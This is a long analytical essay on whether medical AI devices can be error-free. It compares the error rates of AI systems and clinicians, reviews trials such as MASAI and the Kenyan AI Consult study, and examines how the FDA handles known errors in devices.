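In his article for The Conversation, *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate*, which Naked Capitalism reposted in full, Gershenson argues that AI errors may be inevitable. His main evidence is an attempt he and his students made to predict who would finish their degrees on time, using records of more than half a million students at Mexico's national university. The best algorithms, including one written for the task, were right about 80% of the time. Many students had the same grades, age, gender and socioeconomic status, yet some finished on time and others did not. Gershenson estimates that each extra percentage point of accuracy might take 100 times as much data, so more records would have helped little. Some causes of delay, such as a pregnancy or a death in the family, had also not yet happened when the algorithm made its prediction.

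Diseases overlap in a similar way. A fever can come from a respiratory illness or a digestive one, and a cold causes a cough in some people but not others. This overlap causes the irreducible error described earlier. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (Metzner, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) derives the highest accuracy any classifier can reach when categories overlap by a given amount.

Deng's perfect scores are consistent with this. *The Art of Misclassification* (2025) distinguishes a classification problem from a dataset, which is a finite sample of it. Overlap limits accuracy on the problem, so it rules out a device with no operational errors but not one with no training errors.

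The inevitability argument also doesn't answer Deng's objection to errors that a developer has found and could remove, because it doesn't show which errors are unavoidable. Someone whose algorithm predicted only 70% of the Mexican students correctly could also have said that errors are inevitable, even though a better algorithm would have removed a third of those errors. A company that uses the argument to defend a 6% miss rate needs evidence that the lowest achievable rate for its task is close to 6%.

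Doctors often deal with overlap by ordering another test or asking the patient to come back in two days. A program that must answer from one X-ray can't do this. This also qualifies Gershenson's view that human supervision may always be necessary, because a supervisor who sees only what the program sees faces the same limit. Supervision helps when the doctor can find out more or makes different mistakes from the program.

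### How often clinicians are wrong

The parity argument requires a human error rate. Knowable Magazine gives the often-cited average for radiology as 3% to 5%, or about 40 million errors worldwide each year. That total implies roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion examinations a year. But *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of radiology examinations at about 4.2 billion a year, which would mean 126 to 210 million errors. The 40 million figure may come from an older or narrower count of examinations and is best treated as a rough guess.

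Percentages of this kind often come from comparing readers with one another. Lenskjold and colleagues cite a similar range of 3% to 6% for general X-rays, from a 1999 study of disagreement among experienced observers interpreting emergency X-rays. Such a comparison reveals an error when two readers disagree about whether a bone is broken, but not when both overlook a fracture. The rate also depends on the task. For a yes-or-no diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis, human readers differed from experts in 10% to 14% of cases.

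A low overall error rate can also hide many missed diagnoses. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results for about 53,000 women screened this way. The radiologists' sensitivity was 73.8% and their specificity 98.5%. Together with the number of cancers that appeared later, these figures imply that the radiologists were wrong about only 1.7% of the women, even though they missed 26% of the cancers. The overall error rate was low because most women had no cancer and were easy to clear.

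This study has a better reference standard than a second reader's opinion because it counts interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening, or within two years. But some of these cancers were probably invisible or absent on the day of the mammogram, so the 26% is not purely a measure of human carelessness or lack of skill.

A company could therefore accurately report either a 1.7% overall error rate or a 26% miss rate for radiologists in breast screening. If it compares its device's overall error rate with the radiologists' miss rate, the device will look far better than it is. A fair comparison uses the same kind of error, the same patients and the same reference standard.

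### Language models against doctors

Some recent studies meet these conditions fairly well. In April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published a comparison in Science that included randomly selected emergency patients at a large hospital, according to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief. A language model and two experienced physicians gave second opinions on the patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model had only the electronic records and the limited information available to the physicians at the time. According to Science's news report, quoted by Human Progress, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of early emergency cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for the physicians.

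This is good evidence that a language model can give a better second opinion from the records than an experienced doctor. The model was a preview version of OpenAI's o1, as Smithsonian Magazine notes, and was already old when the study appeared, so current models may do better still. However, somebody had to question and examine the patients to produce those records. An outside expert quoted by Medical Brief warned that the study "does not demonstrate that AI is safe for routine clinical use". The model still failed to give a correct or very close diagnosis for about a third of the patients.

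Microsoft reported a larger gap in October 2026. Its system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). The system works through a case step by step and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). It also chose tests with a lower estimated cost (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). But a test on complex cases doesn't measure how often the system would suspect a rare disease in somebody with a cold, and general physicians see many more colds than rare diseases.

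The best systems do better than doctors on difficult written cases, so saying they match doctors there is too modest. Whether a hospital should accept a system that only matches doctors at other tasks depends on values as well as error rates, and many people say it should not.

### How much error people accept from AI

In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) asked Swedes how many mistakes they would allow an AI system to make. In spring 2025 they mailed a questionnaire to 500 randomly chosen physicians and 500 members of the public. It described three tasks, including deciding which people with chest pain need emergency care, and how well humans did them. Respondents then gave the largest number of cases they would allow AI to miss or refer unnecessarily.

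| | Nurse | What physicians required of AI | What the public required of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, of 100 people who need emergency care | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Referred, of 100 people who do not | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted AI to do better than humans at the other two tasks, assessing sore throats and finding heart attacks on heart tracings. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

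The public's answer on chest pain is close to Deng's demand, since it allows no missed emergencies. Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease, because it can label everyone as sick. The respondents also asked for fewer unnecessary referrals, which rules out that solution. Meeting both requirements may be impossible if some heart attacks look just like harmless chest pain when the patient first calls.

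An older and much smaller survey found a similar gap. Lenskjold and colleagues informally polled staff at a Copenhagen radiology department in February 2022, using a phone app at a morning conference. The 44 respondents accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from human readers of knee X-rays but only 6.8% from AI. They included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists, and their answers varied widely. The department's AI program had an error rate of 13%, which exceeded the average accepted for AI, but so did the human readers' rates of 10% to 14%.

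*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of Australian dermatologists conducted in April and May 2024, which received 122 replies, a response rate of 16.2%. Of the respondents, 52% wanted AI that helps dermatologists make a diagnosis to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, but only 38% wanted this of AI that helps non-specialist health workers screen for melanoma. Nearly all dermatologists would fail to meet that standard themselves. The lower requirement for screening makes sense if respondents were considering the alternative, because without the AI a patient might have only a non-specialist's opinion.

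These surveys measure what people say they want before they see the trade-offs. None included a question about whether people would reject an AI that missed fewer emergencies than the nurse but more than they had said they would accept.

### Reasons for a stricter standard

People could be right to ask more of AI, partly because many hospitals may use the same program. Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 10% of cancers. If a second radiologist also misses 10%, and the two radiologists make their mistakes independently, both will miss only 1%. A second copy of the program will miss the same cancers as the first. Real radiologists share some blind spots, so a second reader helps less than this, but a second opinion at another hospital still gives a patient some protection from human error and none from a flaw in software that both hospitals use.

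Such a flaw can also affect one group of patients everywhere. Fortune (2023) describes an algorithm that selected people for extra care by using their past health costs to measure how sick they were. Black patients cost less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm treated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. After correction, the share of Black patients selected for extra care rose from 18% to 47%. A flaw may also develop gradually. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that, during the covid-19 pandemic, an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals became 7 percentage points worse at predicting which cancer patients would die, and that staff learned of this only through a routine check.

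These cases support closer monitoring of AI and separate error rates for different groups of patients. They give less support to requiring a lower overall error rate, since a program could meet a strict average and still fail one group. Defenders of AI can fairly point out that one correction to a shared flaw can reach every hospital much faster than thousands of doctors can change their habits.

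Another reason for strictness is that AI makes mistakes no clinician would make. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders note that people who are bad at calculus will often say they do not know the answer. Language models make mistakes at seemingly random times and give no such warning. A senior doctor can guess which cases will cause a trainee trouble, but lacks the experience to do the same for a program. A missed cancer is equally bad for the patient whether the mistake was odd or ordinary, but if colleagues are less likely to catch odd mistakes, more of them will reach patients, and a hospital should account for this when it compares error rates.

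Gershenson also says that nobody knows whether the developer, the insurer or someone else is responsible when AI misdiagnoses a patient. Matthew DeCamp, a physician and researcher at the University of Colorado, agrees that much is uncertain, but notes in Healthcare Brew (2025) that medicine already divides responsibility between the maker of a CT scanner, the hospital that buys it and the doctors who use the results. Gershenson's point is a weak argument about error rates, because halving a device's errors would not settle who is responsible for the remaining injuries, while clear rules could settle it without any change in the error rate. Whether a court may compare a device with a doctor is covered later, under liability.

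### Reasons against it

*Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (Mazurowski, 2021) argues that holding AI to a stricter standard than radiologists is a double standard. People distrust AI because they cannot see how it reaches its decisions. They trust radiologists, whose decisions are also opaque and biased, because they assume that other people think as they do. Radiologists can give reasons for a decision, but people are poor at explaining how they actually reached one. Because radiology aims to interpret images as accurately as possible, Mazurowski thinks people should have similar expectations and a healthy mistrust of both.

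A double standard can also lead to deaths. Suppose that an AI system refers 92 of every 100 people with chest pain who need emergency care, and 50 of every 100 who do not. It would miss eight emergencies where the Swedish nurse missed 16, and it would send fewer people to hospital unnecessarily. Both the physicians and the public in the survey would reject it. If a health service therefore kept the nurse working alone, it would miss eight more emergencies in every 100, some of them fatal.

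The example assumes that the program's sensitivity would still be 92% in use, but sensitivity can fall at a new site. The nurse's 84% may come from ordinary work and the program's 92% from a favourable test. This is a good reason to require the program to beat the nurse by a margin in the developer's test, and the size of that margin should depend on how much the test patients differed from the health service's own. The margin is mostly unnecessary once the service has measured the program on its own patients.

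It is therefore easier to defend asking for stronger evidence about a medical AI program than requiring it to make fewer errors than people do. A hospital has watched its nurses work for years and knows little about a new program, so it can fairly ask for more tests, more monitoring and separate results for different groups of patients. If the program then proves safer than the nurses, including for the groups it was most likely to fail, refusing it because it is a machine does not protect patients.

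### Clinicians with AI and clinicians without it

Most of these comparisons treat AI and clinicians as alternatives, but many devices advise a clinician who makes the final decision. For these devices, neither the program's error rate nor the doctor's predicts what happens to patients. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. A radiologist will still find some of the 5% that the AI misses. If the two made their mistakes independently and the radiologist always kept the better answer, together they would miss only 0.5%, compared with 5% if the radiologist always agreed with the AI.

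The outcome depends on whether doctors can tell good advice from bad. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw the answer of a language model called CORA, with links to its sources, and could change their own. We can use the published counts to calculate what CORA would have scored alone, and what the physicians would have scored if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it.

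| | Right answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 692 | 94.0% |

The physicians did much better with CORA than without it, but they would have done better still by always copying its answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, they gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of 25 cases if they saw no support. A requirement that AI show its sources could therefore make some of its errors more dangerous.

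This experiment compared the same physicians before and after they saw the advice, so part of the gain could have come from thinking about the question again. A randomised trial with a separate control group avoids this problem. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on such a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that can be sold for medical use in the European Union. Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three difficult cases. Half could use the model, and half worked in their usual way.

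Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with the model and 35.0% without it. In the group with the model, accuracy was only 22% before they used it, so a before-and-after study would have reported a gain of 11 percentage points, although physicians in the control group did just as well with their usual resources. Those with the model took less time, an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206, but they rated their confidence at 57% on average, far above their accuracy. The trial used only three cases, all of rare diseases, and most of the physicians came from other specialties, so it cannot show how useful the model is in ordinary rheumatology.

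Across many such studies, the average benefit is small. Tretow, Ergon and colleagues pooled 42 studies, published up to June 2026, of physicians with and without language models. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), the improvement was 0.22 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average physician with AI would do better than about 59% of physicians without it, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Results varied considerably between specialties and models, and most of the studies were preprints or used simulated settings.

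### What happened in breast screening

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial that supplied the radiologists' miss rate. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The table gives the results per 100,000 women, with the first row calculated from the sensitivity and the rate of interval cancers.

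| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 496 | about 640 |
| Interval cancers | 176 | 155 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial's main purpose was to show that AI did not lead to many more interval cancers, and it succeeded. The rate with AI was 12% lower, and the range of plausible results, from 35% lower to 18% higher, stayed within the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept. A summary by ecancer says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, which is more than the trial proved, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

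The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI helped to find about 144 more cancers per 100,000 women, but reduced interval cancers by only 21 per 100,000. The trial assigned women at random, so about as many women in each group should have had cancer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early will save some women from serious illness, but others may receive treatment for a tumour that would never have harmed them. The trial followed the women for two years, which is not long enough to distinguish these cases.

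These results do not include the AI's error rate, and a hospital does not need it to choose between the two methods. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme and counted what happened to the women, including any cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted the AI. The AI certainly made mistakes, and the researchers could list many of them. Under the strict version of Deng's third premise, those mistakes would be enough to stop its use, even though the alternative in the trial found fewer cancers and took nearly twice the work.

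### The cost of waiting

Under the net benefit argument, results like these are evidence that delay does harm. If the Swedish figures held elsewhere, a programme that screened a million women a year would find about 1,440 fewer cancers at screening for each year it waited for AI software with no known errors. Its radiologists would also spend more time reading normal mammograms. Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, suggests in AJMC that lighter workloads might shorten waiting times for other patients.

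Delay probably does the most harm where care is scarce. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often see patients without a senior colleague to consult. A clinical officer surnamed Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant with an abnormal heart sound. She said she would have sent the child home on any other day, but an AI tool that checked her notes helped her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

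The tool, AI Consult, uses a language model from OpenAI. According to Devex, OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health reported in July 2025 that, across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. One would expect such a drop in errors to help patients recover more often.

Agweyu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, where they assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers were, however, more likely to consider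 the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool.

Better records did not clearly lead to better health, perhaps because most patients recover from common infections whatever the clinician writes. Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most urgent alerts and rated 92% as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but the officers fully followed only 19.5%. The experts considered 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. These alerts were known operational errors in Deng's sense, but an independent review of the serious adverse events found none that the tool had caused. At four US cents per patient, the tool may still be worthwhile if it occasionally catches a heart defect, but the trial does not show that patients are dying because clinics lack it.

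Supporters of the net benefit argument therefore have to show that a device improves care before they can count the harm from waiting. A gain measured at adoption may also shrink later. Naked Capitalism's introduction to Gershenson's article cites a report in The Lancet that doctors who used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding dangerous polyps without it. If the AI then fails or becomes unavailable, patients may get worse care than if the hospital had never bought it.

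Whether a device with known errors should be used depends largely on what the patient would get instead. A chest X-ray program that misses 15% of pneumonias would be a poor replacement for a radiologist who misses 10%, but it might still help that radiologist by catching some of the cases the radiologist misses. In a clinic where nobody can read X-rays until Monday, the same program could find most of the weekend's pneumonias up to two days earlier. Staff would need to know that a negative result does not rule out the disease.

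## Error rates in the regulation of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States, also judges most devices by comparison. It asks whether a new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market or, for a new kind of device, whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A device known to make errors can pass either test. Premise 4 of Deng's argument would stop regulators from approving any conventionally trained model. Deng lists "regulatory mandates" among the reasons to refuse devices known to repeat errors, but FDA has no such mandate and has authorised devices with published error rates. A better objection to FDA's rules is that they let many devices reach the market with little public evidence of how often they are wrong.

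### Comparison with an older device

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that a 1976 law sorts devices into three classes by how much regulation they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls written for their type. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The aim in every class is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which is less than certainty.

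Most devices that need a review take the 510(k) route. At least 90 days before selling the device, the manufacturer notifies FDA, which decides whether it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale (the predicate). Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, describes the test as whether the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, in which FDA weighs the device's probable benefits against its probable risks. Of the 691 AI devices that FDA authorised up to July 2023, 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

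Under 510(k), how much error FDA accepts depends on the predicate. If the predicate misses 13% of cases, a new program that misses 12% can qualify, even if its developer has a list of every patient it missed. The reasoning is the same as in the parity argument, except that the program is compared with an older device instead of a clinician.

Under this approach, small losses in sensitivity can add up. Suppose each of five successive devices is 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. Sensitivity would fall from 87% to 77% by the fifth device, but a study with 200 diseased patients would usually be too small to detect any one of these drops. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes the related criticism that gaps in evidence pass down chains of predicates, many of which never had rigorous clinical testing.

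### A threshold for an autonomous eye test

In April 2018 FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs taken at primary care clinics. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that FDA allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. It had no predicate device, so FDA reviewed it through the De Novo pathway.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The company stopped changing the software before the trial began. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics, where staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes. Three expert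 readers graded these pictures, and their majority vote was the reference standard. The table shows the results for the 819 people who had both a program result and an expert grade.

| | Required | Observed | After statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 90.7% |

The correction was needed because the trial recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to make sure enough participants had the disease.

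The program missed 25 people with more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 without it, so it was wrong about 11% of the people in the table. The company and FDA had these errors on record when FDA authorised the device. Under the strict version of Deng's third premise, no clinic could have used the device.

The program's true sensitivity could have been below the required 85%, because the corrected estimate had a plausible range of 81.8% to 91.2%. Another 40 people had no complete expert grade. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The program also returned no result for 33 people because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. The instructions tell clinics to retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist. If a clinic did neither, the program would in effect detect 173 of 208 people with the disease,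 or 83%.

FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' online device record *IDx-DR*, gives the agency's reasons for accepting the errors. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case that the program missed. Some patients whose retinopathy was missed would also see a specialist at their annual eye examination. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

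The argument about annual examinations is weak, because Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule. Low attendance is the main reason for putting a test in primary care, and someone who has just had a normal result may be even less likely to book an appointment. The point about slow progression is stronger, because most of the cases the program missed were milder ones, which a later test has a reasonable chance of catching. The program flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed that it threatened their sight. In three earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same kind of standard, although those studies involved different patients.

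An almost identical version of the program had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, so it missed about 3% of cases, compared with 13% in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the higher miss rate in the clinics to a better reference standard, inexperienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. If FDA had relied on stored images, as Deng's standard does, it would have judged the device much too favourably.

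The thresholds of 85% and 82.5% applied only to this trial. FDA's special controls for later devices of the same type require companies to report sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, each with its range of uncertainty, but set no minimums. Companies must summarise these results in the labelling, so a clinic can at least compare products.

The predicate route then allowed the accepted error rate to continue. According to Innolitics, a newer version of IDx-DR, which FDA cleared in June 2022, raised sensitivity on data from the original trial from 87.4% to 87.7% and specificity from 89.5% to 90.1%. The share of people who received a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. Four years after the first authorisation, the system still missed about one in eight people with the disease. Deng would probably see this as proof that the rules are too lax, since the developer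 could have trained the new version on every missed case, though it could not then have used the same patients to test whether that version was any better.

### Defects that stay in the software

FDA also has a procedure for defects that a company has found and decided not to correct. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets out the documents that it recommends companies submit with software. One is a list of unresolved anomalies. FDA defines an anomaly as any condition that deviates from the behaviour expected from users' needs, the specifications or similar documents. For each anomaly that remains, the company should provide:

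- a description of the defect
- how the company discovered it and, where possible, its cause
- its effect on safety and effectiveness, and the outcome of that evaluation
- a reason, based on risk, for not correcting it.

An unresolved software defect might be a button that responds slowly, or a measurement that the program rounds incorrectly for images from one old scanner model. Where appropriate, the company should tell users how to work around the defect. The IDx-DR application included a list of unresolved anomalies, but the public summary does not describe them.

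This is almost the reverse of Deng's rule. Premise 4 disqualifies a device with a recorded error until the developer removes the error, whereas FDA's guidance asks the company to record the error in its application and justify leaving it in. Companies therefore have less reason to avoid finding defects. FDA's approach resembles a combination of the correctable and disclosed versions of premise 3. FDA also wants companies to prefer design changes to protective measures such as alarms, to prefer both to written warnings, and to check whether each safety measure creates new hazards.

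Companies often cannot estimate how likely a software failure is. FDA suggests that they may then assume it will happen, by setting its probability to 1, and concentrate on the harm it could do. This is close to Deng's view of known errors, except that Deng would refuse the device because the error is certain to recur, while FDA would still ask how serious the error is.

It is unclear how far the procedure covers wrong diagnoses. If the specification says that a program must detect at least 85% of cases, a single missed case need not count as an anomaly. A tendency to miss pneumonia behind the heart might count, since doctors need a program that checks the whole lung. A company could list every faulty button and leave out the kinds of patient its model often misdiagnoses. FDA could close this gap by asking for a list of the model's known weaknesses, with the same kind of explanation for each.

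The procedure also relies heavily on the company's judgement. The company writes the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to its own product, although FDA reviews the result. A hospital or patient may never see the list.

Deng argues that error-free training makes some of FDA's standards outdated, and cites a document on managing AI devices throughout their life, which FDA issued as a draft in January 2025. In it, FDA asks for performance figures on data independent of the training data. Deng's results include no such figures, so they do not show that FDA is asking for too little. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) raise a different problem in *FDA Oversight*, that FDA designed its frameworks for devices that do not change. FDA has responded partly by authorising some future changes in advance, through predetermined change control plans.

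### Errors that medicine already allows

Several other parts of medicine have written limits on acceptable error. The table gives American examples. The first is an FDA recommendation, the next three are federal rules for laboratories, and the last is expert advice.

| What is tested | Error allowed |
|---|---|
| Home blood glucose meter | 5% of readings may be more than 15% away from the laboratory value, and 1% more than 20% away |
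| Laboratory glucose test | 1 of 5 test samples may fall outside the permitted margin, generally 8% |
| Laboratory blood grouping | None of 5 test samples |
| Reader of cervical smears | 1 of 10 slides, but no high-grade lesion or cancer called normal |
| Reader of screening mammograms | Suggested limits of 25% missed cancers and 12% false alarms |

A person with diabetes who uses a home meter four times a day takes 1,460 readings a year. If the meter only just meets the FDA's recommendation, about 73 of those readings will be off by more than 15%, including about 15 that are off by more than 20%. The FDA recommends a stricter standard for meters in hospitals, where patients are sicker and staff may use the result to set a dose of insulin. At all but low glucose levels, 95% of hospital readings should be within 12% of the laboratory value and 98% within 15%.

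Laboratories have to pass proficiency tests, in which an outside organisation sends them samples whose correct results it knows. The organisation usually sends five samples for each type of test, three times a year. For most tests, at least four of the five results must be acceptable. A laboratory that fails repeatedly can be ordered to stop offering the test.

Blood grouping is the closest thing in medicine to Deng's standard, because the laboratory must get every test sample right. Strictness is reasonable here because the wrong blood can kill a patient within hours, the right answer is rarely in dispute, and existing methods are extremely reliable. Unlike a perfect score on training data, a perfect score on these samples is evidence about the laboratory's ordinary work, because the samples are new to it. But the evidence is weak, since a laboratory that got 1% of samples wrong would still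 have an 86% chance of getting all 15 right in a year. A regulator therefore could not infer from a perfect score that the laboratory never makes a mistake.

A standard can treat errors differently according to the harm they do. For example, people who read cervical smears take a test of ten slides and need 90 points out of 100 to pass. Calling a high-grade lesion or a cancer normal loses enough points to fail the test, but a less serious mistake may not.

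Standards for mammography are looser. Federal rules require each facility to follow up positive mammograms and to review each reader's results at least once a year, but they set no minimum accuracy. In 2010 Patricia Carney and colleagues published the limits in the table, which a panel of experienced radiologists had proposed for identifying readers who might need more training. The Swedish radiologists in the MASAI trial, whose sensitivity was 73.8%, would fall just short of the limit for sensitivity. However, the American limit is easier to reach, because American audits usually count cancers that appear within one year of screening, while the trial counted those that appeared within two.

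Regulators could treat AI in much the same way. An independent organisation could keep a collection of recent X-rays with well-established diagnoses, run each company's program on a new selection every year and publish the results. This would be easier in one respect than testing laboratories, because copying an image costs almost nothing and the organisation could use hundreds of cases instead of five. With 200 diseased patients, it could measure a sensitivity of around 85% to within about 5 percentage points. It would have to keep the images secret and replace them regularly so that developers could not train on them.

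Medical AI can be harder to check than a glucose meter. A laboratory can compare a meter with a better method within minutes, but confirming what a suspicious shadow on a scan is may take two years. Disagreement between experts and differences between hospitals would also limit what a central test could show. Each hospital would still need some local testing, just as laboratories run daily checks between proficiency tests. Regulators can still set error limits for tasks with a firm reference standard, as the IDx-DR trial shows.

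### What companies publish

A hospital can compare a device with such a limit only if it can find the device's error rate, which FDA's public summaries often omit. The summaries for the 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023 gave the following information.

| Information in the public summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people or cases in the study | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
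| Specificity | 152 | 22.0% |
| Results for groups such as women or older people | 60 | 8.7% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 43 | 6.2% |
| Effects on patients' health | 3 | 0.4% |

Devices in that three-quarters may still have been tested for accuracy, since FDA's reviewers can see results that the public summary omits. Sensitivity may also not apply to some AI devices, such as those that sharpen images or plan radiotherapy. But hospitals that have not seen the omitted results cannot use them to choose between products.

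The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that reported one. If a fifth of those people had the disease and the device's measured sensitivity was 90%, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 80% to 95%. At 80%, the device would miss twice as many patients with the disease as it would at 90%.

Evidence about patients' health is even scarcer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared* covers devices authorised up to December 5, 2025, and links only 34 of them to registered trials. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure. Only three trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had linked trials. The researchers located trials through links in FDA's summaries, so they could have missed studies that universities or hospitals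 ran independently. Even if the true number were several times higher, most devices would have no such trial.

The FDA does not always need a trial of health outcomes to make a sensible decision, because a more accurate test will usually help patients if treatment for the disease is known to work. But the randomised trials described earlier found that better advice or records did not always lead to better care, so accuracy alone can be a poor guide to whether a device helps patients.

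### What recalls reveal

Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls up to November 2024, involving 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%). Some devices had several recalls, and the researchers counted each combination of a device and a recall number separately. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

The 43% figure is a share of recalls, not of devices. Only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year, and about 8% had one within five years. A few products can also account for many of the recalls. Of the 691 devices in the set, 40 had a total of 113 recalls, and one device had 27 of them.

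Lee and colleagues still have a reasonable case that the review process overlooks some early failures, because a trial on new patients might have exposed a fault that appears within months of sale. They suggest that FDA require such trials, or issue clearances that lapse unless the company provides confirming data. Tinglong Dai, the study's senior researcher, told MedTech Dive that 510(k) does not require clinical studies for most AI devices "and so people don't do it". Dai suggested that FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the company had no public clinical data or proof of real-world effectiveness. In 2023 FDA drafted three documents on improving 510(k), including advice on when a company might need clinical data, but it had not finalized any of them when the study appeared in August 2025.

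Clearances that expire would fit the evidence better than Deng's ban, because a company could keep its product on the market by measuring the product's errors and publishing the results.

The link between missing evidence and recalls is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjustment for other differences, their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with other companies' devices, a stronger association than the one with missing validation. Large companies may sell more units, have more users to notice faults and report problems more consistently, so more recalls need not mean worse products.

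Of the 903 devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%) by August 2024. Devices whose records did not say whether there had been a clinical study had an estimated recall risk 1.39 times as high, at any given time, as devices that had one. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with either a slightly lower or a much higher risk. The researchers treated an 80% probability of a higher risk as sufficient evidence, which is a lenient standard.

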